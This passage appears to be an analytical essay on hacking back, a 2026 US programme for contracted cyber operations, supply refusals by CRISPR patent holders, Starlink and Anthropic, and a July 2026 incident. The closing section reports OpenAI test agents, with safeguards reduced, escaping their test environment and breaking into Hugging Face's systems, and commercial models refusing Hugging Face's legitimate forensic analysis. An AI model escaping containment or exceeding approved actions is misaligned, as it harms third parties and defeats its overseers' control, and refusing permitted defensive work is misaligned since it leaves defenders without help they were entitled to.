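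Attackers can also mislead investigators on purpose. The program that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics was written to look like the work of North Korean hackers, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. Kerr warned in 2005 that legalising counterattacks would encourage this kind of deception. Somebody with a grudge against the clinic could route attacks on several companies through its server and wait for one of them to retaliate. The unilateralist's curse makes this easier, because only one company needs to be careless about evidence.

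Lin answers that self-defence doesn't normally require knowing who the attacker is, since someone may fight off a masked man without identifying him first. That is true, but the bank would be acting against a dentist's hijacked server, while the attacker is somewhere else. If the clinic had ignored warnings to update its software, it might bear some slight responsibility on McMahan's account, though hardly enough to justify destroying its patients' records. Lin also compares hijacked computers to people with an infectious disease, whom officials may quarantine even though they have done nothing wrong. The comparison supports isolating the server, which the bank can already do for its own network by blocking it, much more than it supports wiping the disk.

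The bank could also provoke a foreign government. If the thieves share servers with an intelligence service, that service might mistake the bank's counterattack for an American operation and retaliate against somebody else. Lin thinks people exaggerate this danger, since states have long tolerated minor border clashes without going to war. But the bank would keep the benefits of hacking back while other Americans bore much of the risk, and it can't know what else is going on between the two governments.

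Lin concluded that the usual ethical objections were weaker than they looked and that a lot depended on whether hacking back works. Hacking back often wouldn't help the bank much, because the thieves can copy the files elsewhere before the engineers get in and can rent another server in minutes. If they do, the damage to the clinic would bring no extra protection, and the hack would fail the necessity test even if the bank had correctly identified the attacker.

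### The conditions that reformers proposed

Few supporters of hacking back want to leave it unregulated. Jay Kesan and Ruperto Majuca used game theory to argue that the best rule would allow a counterstrike only when the police and courts can't help effectively, the counterstrike has a serious prospect of hitting the attacker rather than a third party, and the damage it can prevent outweighs the damage it may do to third parties.

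Kesan later wrote *Mitigative Counterstriking* (2012) with Carol Hayes. They defend counterstrikes that reduce the harm from an attack in progress but reject those meant to punish the attacker. They want counterstrikers to pay for damage to innocent third parties, and they would rather have the government work with private firms than have every victim act on its own.

The duty to pay gives the counterstriker a reason to be careful. Suppose the bank expects shutting down the server to save it $150,000 and cause the clinic $200,000 of damage. The bank would gain from going ahead if it didn't have to pay for the damage, but having to pay would leave it $50,000 worse off, so it should leave the server alone. The rule works only if the clinic can find out who attacked it and money can make up for the damage. If a hospital's equipment fails during an operation, the result may be a loss that no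 payment can repair.

The Active Cyber Defense Certainty bill, which the Georgia congressman Tom Graves introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, would have written some of these conditions into the Act, but it never became law. A victim of persistent intrusions could have entered the attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt the attack, or watch the attacker's methods. The victim could not have intentionally destroyed other people's data, recklessly caused injury or financial loss, or threatened public safety. The bill's findings recommended that only qualified defenders who were highly confident of the attacker's identity should act. The defender would also have had to notify an FBI-led task force and wait for an acknowledgement, but would not have needed the FBI's approval. The bill offered a defence only against criminal charges, so Americans whose computers the defender had targeted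 could still have sued.

The bill would have protected the clinic only in part. It excluded intentional remote access to an intermediary's computer, so the bank could not knowingly have broken into the clinic's server. But a bank that sincerely believed the server belonged to the criminals would not have broken that rule.

Other governments have backed a ban. In November 2018, France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a non-binding declaration. It asks supporters to prevent companies and other non-state actors from hacking back "for their own purposes or those of other non-State actors," but leaves open whether a company may hack for a government's purposes. Hundreds of companies endorsed it, including Microsoft and Google, which have the skills to hack back. The United States stayed out at first and joined in 2021.

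### The memorandum of 12 August 2026

President Trump's memorandum of 12 August 2026, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), uses that opening. It orders the National Coordination Center, an interagency body in Virginia, to set up a programme in which American companies carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. Surveillance operations involve secretly entering a computer to collect information. Effects operations can disrupt or destroy systems and data.

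A company must first pass vetting and sign a contract with the Department of Justice or the Department of Homeland Security. The vetting covers technical skill, past operations, staff and premises, and the departments must review each company at least once a year. The memorandum allows but does not oblige the departments to require a bond of at least $1 million, although several news reports described the bond as compulsory. A company forfeits its bond if it breaks the contract.

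The company can also sign commercial agreements with other businesses and use their information to propose operations. The Ohio bank could hand its evidence to a participating company, which could propose an operation against the thieves. These agreements help the government learn about attacks, but they could also give the company a commercial interest in finding targets. The company must disclose the agreements to the centre.

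Two executive directors, one from each department, run the programme. They must review every proposed operation, consult each other, and give written approval and direction before the company acts. They must also follow operating procedures, due within 60 days, to keep different agencies' operations from interfering with one another. The Department of Justice must check whether an operation aimed at an American, or one that raises constitutional or international obligations, needs a court's permission first.

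The only permitted targets are foreign groups that commit computer crime against the United States, its people or its interests. A group is off limits if it is an institutional part of a foreign government or operates wholly under a foreign government's direction, but officials must assume it is neither unless they have clear intelligence otherwise. A gang that takes some orders from a government but otherwise steals for itself could still be a target, so CSIS goes too far in describing all state-associated groups as off limits.

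This presumption is riskiest where the facts are hardest to establish. DiMolfetta (2026), in *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program*, reports that criminal hackers in Russia are hard to tell from the government. CSIS makes the same point about North Korea and China, and estimates that working out a group's connections could take months. Officials may lose the chance to act if they wait for the answer, but if they don't wait, they may send a company into an operation run by a foreign intelligence service.

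The directors may not approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. This rules out an operation like Alder's, which would probably kill 20 people. But the word "likely" leaves room for an operation with, say, a 10% chance of causing a death, and the memorandum doesn't limit what somebody more senior than the two directors might approve. A separate, stricter rule requires a company to tell the centre at once if it comes to reasonably believe that an approved operation may cause such harm.

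A company that finds it has exceeded its approval must stop, limit the effects and report to the centre, which notifies the Department of Justice. The memorandum's examples all involve an American person, a computer in the United States, or a computer that an American controls. The Rotterdam clinic would therefore have to rely on the general rule, and nobody is required to tell it what happened.

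### Whose decision it is

Under the programme, a participating company's engineers may, with approval, do what the bank's engineers wanted to do, but the bank's own engineers still may not. Law firms have therefore described it in ways that seem opposite but are both correct. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) says in its title that the government is deputising private companies, while Mondaq's *Navigating The New Presidential Memorandum On Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* denies that the memorandum authorises private "hack back" at all.

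The memorandum relies on an existing exemption in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Paul, Weiss' *White House Establishes Program* explains that the memorandum describes the companies' operations as part of federal law enforcement, apparently so that the exemption covers them. A participating company therefore acts on state orders rather than unilaterally as a private actor. It can propose a target, but officials make the decision.

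| | Active Cyber Defense Certainty bill | August 2026 programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The victim | Two federal officials |
| Who carries out the operation | The victim, or someone it directs | A vetted American company under contract |
| What must happen first | The FBI acknowledges a notice | The officials approve the operation in writing |
| Permitted target | The computer of a persistent attacker | Foreign criminal groups |
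| Destroying other people's data | Not allowed intentionally | Allowed with approval |
| Claims for damage | Americans targeted could sue | No provision for compensation |

Companies that hack under state control face some restrictions that private hackers don't. The constitutional limits on searches apply to the government and its agents, so Paul, Weiss warns that a participating company might need a warrant for some surveillance. Those limits generally don't protect foreigners abroad, so they protect an American whose computer the thieves have hijacked more than they protect the clinic.

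State control also undermines Lin's reply that a private counterattack could be treated as a minor border incident, rather than a cause of escalation, because no government had ordered it. International law generally holds a state responsible for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control. If a participating company damages a Russian ministry's server by mistake, Russia can blame the United States and point to the written approval. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* warns that badly judged operations could intensify the campaigns that hostile governments run with criminals. But the officials can consult diplomats and intelligence agencies beforehand, which the bank could not do.

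Supporters of a more independent role for companies often cite privateers, the private shipowners whom governments once licensed to capture enemy vessels. Privateers could choose which enemy ships to chase and keep much of what they took. According to KMUW's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026), two Republican congressmen have proposed legislation for cyber privateers, but the memorandum doesn't create any.

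But the old system was fairer to bystanders in one respect. An American law of 1812 required privateers to post bonds that covered damage they did outside their commission. They also had to bring captured ships before a court, which could return a ship to its owner and order the captor to pay for a wrongful seizure. A company in the August 2026 programme may also have to post a bond, but it forfeits the money for breaking its contract with the government. The memorandum provides no hearing for the clinic.

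### Who pays for a mistake

The clinic would find it hard to recover anything in America. The memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court. If the clinic sued the participating company, the company could cite *Yearsley*, a 1940 Supreme Court decision that protects contractors who do what the government validly authorised and directed. Suing the government would be no easier, because the main statute allowing such claims excludes those that arise abroad. The clinic's best chance would be to show that the company had disobeyed its instructions. If everyone had followed the rules but the approved target was wrong, the clinic might get nothing, much like the owners whose buildings came down in the San Francisco fire.

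The companies also face risks. *License To Hack?*, a client alert by the law firm Crowell & Moring published on Mondaq, says that the memorandum does not protect them from civil claims for collateral damage. It adds that if the government prosecutes a hacker using evidence from an operation, the defendant might obtain details of the company's tools and staff in court. *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators* (Weinstein, Podair and Saini, 2026) raised similar doubts in October. CSIS reports that companies also fear retaliation that could endanger their staff, particularly if the targets include Mexican drug cartels.

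CSIS wants Congress to give participating companies blanket legal protection for the first year and then review it. This would probably persuade more of them to join. But it would remove the incentive for care that Kesan and Hayes wanted to create, unless Congress made the government pay the clinic instead.

An American exemption also doesn't bind a Dutch prosecutor. Engadget's *US government to allow private companies to carry out cyberattacks* notes that the memorandum doesn't address what happens if another country charges a company or its employees. The United States has itself charged foreign hackers, including some who worked for their governments, so it would be in a weak position to object to such charges. An engineer who had entered the clinic's server might risk arrest when travelling in Europe.

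The main objection to hacking back has always been that people attack the wrong computer. A classified annex governs how officials check that a target is a criminal group, so outsiders can't tell whether the directors must be 60% or 99% sure before they approve an operation. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published method would help criminals imitate somebody else. The programme's first report, due by 8 February 2027, goes to the homeland security adviser and the National Cyber Director. The memorandum doesn't require anyone to send it to Congress or publish it.

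Automation could make the programme harder to supervise. The memorandum directs the centre to automate parts of it where appropriate, and Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* warns that AI agents in offensive operations would be more likely to exceed what officials had approved. A duty to stop on discovering a mistake is less useful if the agent completes the operation before anyone checks its work.

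### From August to November 2026

The first reactions from industry were cautious. Stacy O'Mara, chief policy officer of the security company Armadin, told KMUW she was waiting to see what legal authority and protection companies would get. Arthur Tellis, a former Defense Department staffer, expected companies to be better at surveillance than at disrupting criminals. If he is right, the programme's most useful operations may also be the least destructive. CSIS suggests starting with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets.

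China revised its law on mobilising civilian resources for national defence 16 days after Trump signed the memorandum. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* presents the two moves as similar. The timing alone is poor evidence that the memorandum prompted the revision, since governments rarely draft and pass such revisions in two weeks.

The departments had until 11 October to finish the operating procedures, and it is unclear whether they did. Four days later, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was still laying the groundwork and had not settled how to pay companies or protect them. Even once finished, the procedures might never be published in full, because parts of them have to follow the classified annex.

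The National Cyber Director is one of the two officials due to receive the programme's first report. Sean Cairncross lost that post in November, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is filling in while the Senate considers Kirsten Davies for the job, according to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026).

On 19 November the Justice and Homeland Security departments announced a Threat Disruption Center within the same National Coordination Center. It passes intelligence about scams to companies, which can then pause victims' payments, ban scammers' accounts and take down malicious domains. *DOJ, DHS partner on new unit tackling scams and cybercrime* (Greig, 2026) reports that TRM Labs, which runs the center's investigations platform, said the center had already moved to take down more than 1,600 scam websites. A bank can refuse to send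 a payment without breaking into anyone's computer. Help Net Security reports that companies here can act independently under their own terms of service, while seizures still need a court's authority.

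## Withholding supply: gene-editing licences, Starlink and military uses of Claude

If Birch's new version can't run without a component Alder makes, Alder could stop Friday's release by declining to sell the component. Birch would keep everything it already owned and could look for another supplier. Birch has no general right to Alder's goods, so Alder normally needs no more justification than any firm that turns down a customer. Disabling the servers, by contrast, would take away something Birch has a right to.

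Alder needs a better reason to withhold the component if it has promised to supply it, in which case Birch could sue for breach of contract, or if people have come to depend on it. McMahan discussed such dependence in a 1993 article on withdrawing aid. In one of his cases, a boy plugs a cracked dyke with his finger for hours, then gives up and goes home, and the town floods. In another, a worker seals a pipe that is leaking poison into the water supply, but returns a year later and removes the seal. McMahan thinks the boy lets people die, because his protection required his continued effort, while the worker kills people, because the seal would have kept working without him.

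By the same reasoning, Alder would be allowing harm if it stopped running a service that needs its daily work. If it remotely disabled components it had already sold, it would be doing harm, and would need about as much justification as an intruder would. Allowing harm can still be wrong, as it is when the boy lets the town flood because he is bored or hungry.

Withholding supply can also be harder to scrutinise than interference. An intruder who is caught must answer to a court, but a supplier who refuses to sell usually owes nobody an explanation. This matters little when several firms sell the same product, but a sole supplier decides who can have it.

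### Conditions in gene-editing licences

CRISPR-Cas9 is a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, letting researchers alter particular genes. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, owns some of the main patents on it. In 2016 the Broad licensed the tool to Monsanto, whose crops the English campaigners had uprooted, but excluded three uses.

The first was gene drives, genetic changes built to spread through wild populations because nearly all offspring inherit them, instead of the usual half. Scientific American reported that a drive could reach a whole population within a few generations, and that the National Research Council had warned of unknown threats to ecosystems. Monsanto also could not do smoking-related tobacco research or make sterile seeds, which would force farmers to buy new seed every year.

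The Broad now applies similar terms to agricultural licences generally. It says in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture* that it consulted outside experts first. The tobacco restriction is narrow because scientists also use the plant for basic research and to make therapeutic proteins. The Broad's medical licences exclude editing the human germline, meaning changes that a person's descendants would inherit, according to its *Principles for disseminating scientific innovations*.

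Monsanto had little to complain about, since it gained a tool and lost nothing it already had. It is harder to say whether the Broad should be making such rules. It says it restricts uses that are socially irresponsible in light of current science and "societal consensus", but it decides for itself what the consensus is. Its judgement is easiest to defend where a public body has already reached the same view. For example, the United Nations Convention on Biological Diversity had recommended that nobody develop sterile seeds.

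The main argument for such licences is that a patent holder can set terms while legislators are still learning what the technology does. According to BioEdge, several American academics argued in *Nature Biotechnology* that ethical licensing is a necessary complement to legislation. Shobita Parthasarathy, a science policy scholar, argued in *Nature* in 2018 that governments should use the patent system to regulate gene editing instead of leaving this to patent holders. CRISPR has so many uses, affecting so many people, that it's often unclear which restrictions would do more good than harm. A gene drive in mosquitoes might damage an ecosystem, but it might also help control malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year.

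Kevin Esvelt, who helped develop the idea of CRISPR gene drives, planned to enforce a gene-drive patent against academics who used the technology without disclosing their research plans and the safety and ethical issues involved. This would require less trust in Esvelt than a ban, because he would decide only that researchers must publish their plans, and everyone else could judge those plans. It would also reduce the unilateralist's curse by giving others a chance to point out a mistake before anyone released a gene drive.

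### What a patent can and can't stop

A patent usually lasts 20 years from filing. The Broad filed its first CRISPR application in December 2012, so its earliest patents should expire in about 2033. Some gene drives may only just be ready for release by then. An American patent also applies only in the United States, so a laboratory can ignore it by working in a country where nobody has obtained an equivalent, though the mosquitoes it releases may spread to other countries.

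Research exemptions weaken Esvelt's plan further. Many European countries allow experiments on a patented invention, but American law is much stricter. In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), a federal appeals court held that research serving a university's business of teaching and attracting grants doesn't qualify for the exemption, even if the university makes no profit from it. Esvelt's threat would be stronger against a private American university than against a German one. But American state universities, some of which have gene-drive laboratories, are largely immune from patent damages under a 1999 Supreme Court decision.

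The Broad's own policies leave a similar gap. The Broad and the seed company Pioneer jointly offer agricultural licences that keep the ethical restrictions. But the Broad Institute's *Removing a major CRISPR licensing roadblock in agriculture* says the arrangement also makes patents freely available to academic and non-profit researchers, who do much of the work on gene drives. The restrictions therefore limit seed companies more than the people most likely to build a gene drive.

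A patent holder can also be too restrictive. The University of California and its partners own competing CRISPR patents, so a developer may need permission from several owners, and the most cautious one can block a useful project. American law provides some remedies. Since 2006 judges have had more freedom to award a patent holder money instead of ordering an infringer to stop, and they must consider the public interest. The federal government can also use any patented invention, or let a contractor use it, if it compensates the owner.

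Commercial restrictions can also include a remedy for the companies they exclude. The Broad gives companies exclusive rights to develop some human therapies because it thinks they wouldn't otherwise invest enough. But after an initial period, another company can present a plan for a gene that the main licensee isn't pursuing, as the Broad Institute's *Information about licensing CRISPR systems, including for clinical use* explains. The main licensee then has a fixed time to respond. A similar procedure could let applicants challenge an ethical restriction, ideally with someone other than the patent holder deciding.

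There is less protection against a patent holder who is too permissive. If the Broad dropped its gene-drive restriction, people who objected would have no licence to enforce and would have to ask a legislature to act.

### Starlink over Crimea and Kherson

Starlink is the satellite internet service of SpaceX, a company run by Elon Musk. Ukraine's armed forces came to rely on it after Russia's invasion in February 2022, and no other supplier could have replaced it quickly.

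In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in Crimea, but the drones lost their Starlink connection. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, published a year later, said that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk replied that there had been no coverage there to turn off, and that he had refused an urgent request to activate it. Isaacson then corrected his account, saying that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage extended to Crimea and had asked Musk to switch it on when they discovered that it did not.

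The correction matters because refusing to extend a service is easier to justify than cutting it off in the middle of an attack. Musk first said he refused because agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He later added that American sanctions prevented SpaceX from serving Crimea without the government's approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from the president. If the sanctions did apply, the American government had already made the decision for him. If he was acting on his fear of escalation, he was relying on his own estimate of how Russia would respond, and governments had much better information about that.

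Musk also ordered an actual shutdown during Ukraine's counteroffensive that autumn, Reuters reported on 25 July 2025. Deccan Herald's version of the report, *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025), cites three people familiar with the order who said he told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson. RBC-Ukraine adds that employees deactivated at least a hundred terminals and that the shutdown probably also affected Russian-held territory, including parts of Donetsk.

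Ukrainian forces were trying to encircle Russian troops near the town of Beryslav at the time, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. In *Reuters*, a summary of the investigation for the Ukrainian site Babel, Brovko writes that the loss of communications disrupted drones and artillery and upset the plan. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate but didn't say which parts were wrong. Musk probably gave the order, but this isn't established because the sources are anonymous.

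If the report is correct, the Kherson shutdown is much harder to defend than the refusal over Crimea. Starlink depends on SpaceX's continuing work, as the dyke depends on the boy's finger, so McMahan might class the shutdown as allowing harm. But soldiers had planned an operation around the service and apparently weren't warned in time to change it. Governments and private donors had also paid for many of the terminals, so SpaceX wasn't just ending a gift. If SpaceX was worried about escalation, it could have raised this with Washington first.

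Several bodies could in principle have held SpaceX to account. Ukraine could have threatened to stop using Starlink, but it needed the service too badly for the threat to be credible. The American government had more power, because it licenses SpaceX's satellites and is one of the company's largest customers. Congress could demand testimony, and in September 2023 the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee said the committee was looking into the matter. Ukrainian soldiers had little prospect of suing over a service somebody else had bought or donated.

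None of these bodies could do much about an order they didn't know about, and the public learned of the Kherson order almost three years after it was given. A contract can solve part of this problem by specifying where the service must work and how much notice the company must give before changing it. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink services for Ukraine, and the purchase gave a government a more formal say in how the services worked.

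### Claude and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, stated its restrictions before the Pentagon used the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out mostly undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed some offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, which existed only in the contract.

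In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare and might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also said that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind.

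A developer is well placed to judge whether its product is reliable, just as a manufacturer can say how much weight a ladder will bear, but it has no special authority to decide whether surveillance law is out of date. Anthropic may well be right about the law, but Congress is responsible for changing it, so Anthropic's stronger claim is that it shouldn't have to take part in the surveillance in the meantime.

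On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and stop others from working with it. The government might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave some up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even work unrelated to defence.

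Anthropic's refusal did little to limit what the Pentagon could do. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* reports that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. xAI, another rival, had reportedly signed an agreement earlier that week. As an attempt to stop military uses of AI, the refusal would therefore fail, but a firm may also refuse because it doesn't want to contribute to something it thinks is wrong.

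The availability of other suppliers also weakens Hegseth's complaint that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations. But he had some grounds for concern, since a Pentagon official said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception. In a crisis, a commander would then have needed a private employee's approval for a restricted use. A fixed restriction is easier to defend, because the military can plan around it or buy something else. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier if it preferred.

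The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the government's case on grounds of accountability. It argues that decisions about war must rest with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. This is a good argument against letting a company supervise operations, but a weaker one against letting it decline certain work in advance, since voters have no claim to a particular firm's labour unless a law gives them one. Just Security's *Big Tech’s Moment of Truth on AI Safety* adds that what counts as lawful can depend on classified interpretations, which the public can't examine.

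### Two rulings on the Pentagon's response

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes.

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, on buying for national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
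| Main finding | The government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it | The department reasonably feared that Claude's design might prevent tasks it considered authorised |
| Effect | A permanent injunction blocks that designation and related agency actions | The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems and its contractors' defence work |

The courts also drew different conclusions from Anthropic's lack of access to Claude. The California judge, Rita Lin, found that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model after delivering it to the Pentagon. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court's majority thought a model's training could constrain military operations even without later access. The majority accepted that Anthropic probably had good intentions, but said that what mattered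 was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the statute doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading better protects the government's interest in candour, because a supplier that can be blacklisted for openly stating a limit has reason to keep quiet about limits its customers need to know about.

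On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It said the decision left American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government replied that the case raised no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

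Neither court ordered Anthropic to provide Claude without its restrictions, and Lin said the department was free to choose another supplier. The government didn't carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so the litigation leaves open whether that law could force an AI company to drop its terms.

### Refusing alone and refusing together

American competition law generally lets a firm choose its customers. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919), but made an exception for refusals meant to create or maintain a monopoly. In *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985), a company that controlled three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It also refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at full price. The Court upheld a verdict against the company, partly because it had no good business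 reason for giving up those sales.

The Court has since treated *Aspen* as close to the limit of antitrust liability. European law more often requires a dominant firm to supply its competitors. If Alder made the only suitable component and had sold it to Birch for years, a sudden refusal would closely resemble the one in *Aspen*. Alder would want records showing that it stopped selling because of its safety tests and offered to resume sales once Birch fixed the flaw.

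Competitors who agree to refuse supply together run a much greater legal risk. In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), makers of women's clothes had agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, and they enforced the agreement with their own investigators and tribunals. The Court held the boycott unlawful and said that even a state law against copying would not have justified it. Rivals who jointly cut off Birch could therefore lose in court even if Birch had broken the law.

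A sincere concern for safety isn't a reliable defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court wouldn't consider whether competition itself was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of it. But joint action isn't always illegal. Judges often weigh its benefits against its effects on competition, and many industry safety standards survive that test.

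These rules also affect AI companies. *Just Security* urged the leading developers to act collectively in rejecting the Pentagon's terms. Each could lawfully have decided on its own to refuse, even knowing that the others would probably do the same. But if they had agreed with each other to refuse, they would have risked a case from the federal government, which was both the customer and an enforcer of competition law. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that even an unfounded fear of such cases can discourage useful cooperation, including joint tests and agreements to pause development. He wants legislation and official guidance to clarify what is allowed, and Anthropic has asked regulators for similar guidance.

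Competition law therefore makes it harder to correct for the unilateralist's curse. Alder may refuse to supply Birch based on its own 2% estimate, but if five component makers compare their tests and then agree to cut Birch off, they risk an antitrust case. Suspicion is reasonable if the five also compete with Birch. Under American law, they could more safely take their combined results to the regulator and ask it to stop the release, because competitors may jointly petition the government even for something that would hurt a rival.

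## Hugging Face stops another company's AI agents, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that users upload and download. A supplier can cut off a customer only if it knows who the customer is, and Hugging Face did not know whose agents these were. It shut them out of its own systems, told the police and the public, and learned a week after the break-in ended that they belonged to OpenAI.

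### The break-in and the response

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. It meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they escaped the test environment and inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level access to several server clusters.

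Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's own monitoring caught the break-in, using AI to sort security alerts and connect the important ones. Detection seems to have taken a while. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarises a longer account the company published on 27 July, says that several tools raised alerts but nobody put them together during the attack. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed it down.

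The agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face also closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

Hugging Face needed much less justification for stopping the agents than Alder would need to disable Birch's servers. Nobody has a right to run programs uninvited on another company's computers, so OpenAI lost nothing it was entitled to. The halt was also proportionate, because most of the burden fell on Hugging Face itself and the agents had gained control over parts of a platform from which many people download software. If they had tampered with a popular model, the damage could have spread well beyond the company. Hugging Face had no gentler way to remove an intruder than to cut off its access. The unilateralist's curse was not a problem either,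 since only Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its systems, and it could have restored access if it had shut out a legitimate customer by mistake.

The danger was smaller than it must have looked at the time. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with cybersecurity tests. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face ended it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators it identified. The remaining agents had found little that helped them with their test.

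But the attack was still under way. The timeline that noze summarises lists about 7,700 actions on 11 July, 3,900 on 12 July and 1,100 on 13 July. Agents were still changing files in one of Hugging Face's private code repositories on 13 July. Lazar's standard requires judging the company on the evidence it had. By that standard it was right to act, because it could not have known that the agents would soon run out of time.

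### When commercial AI models refused to help

Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions to find out what the agents had done. It first tried commercial AI models, which *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The analysis involved showing the models real attack commands, and their safety measures blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

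Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Hugging Face says that using AI let it complete in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Because Hugging Face ran the model itself, the stolen credentials also stayed inside the company.

Anthropic had in effect withheld supply, though apparently no employee considered Hugging Face's request. Such a rule makes sense because a model that helped everyone who claimed to be a defender would also help many attackers. But it can hurt the people it is meant to protect. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had collected. Any stolen password the company missed could have let an intruder back in.

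Fortune (2026) reported that Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only in mid-June, so a month earlier Hugging Face would have had to use a different model. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models, and it advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an emergency. The advice is reasonable, but a customer can plan around a restriction only if it knows about it, and Hugging Face had not expected this one.

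Exceptions for vetted defenders would reduce the problem. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives security teams greater access to its models' cyber capabilities. But this meant that OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, decided whether Hugging Face qualified for help.

### A week without a suspect

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July but could not identify the attacker. It wrongly suggested that the attacker had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model without any. The attack came mainly from a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still identified the attacker only as an AI agent system.

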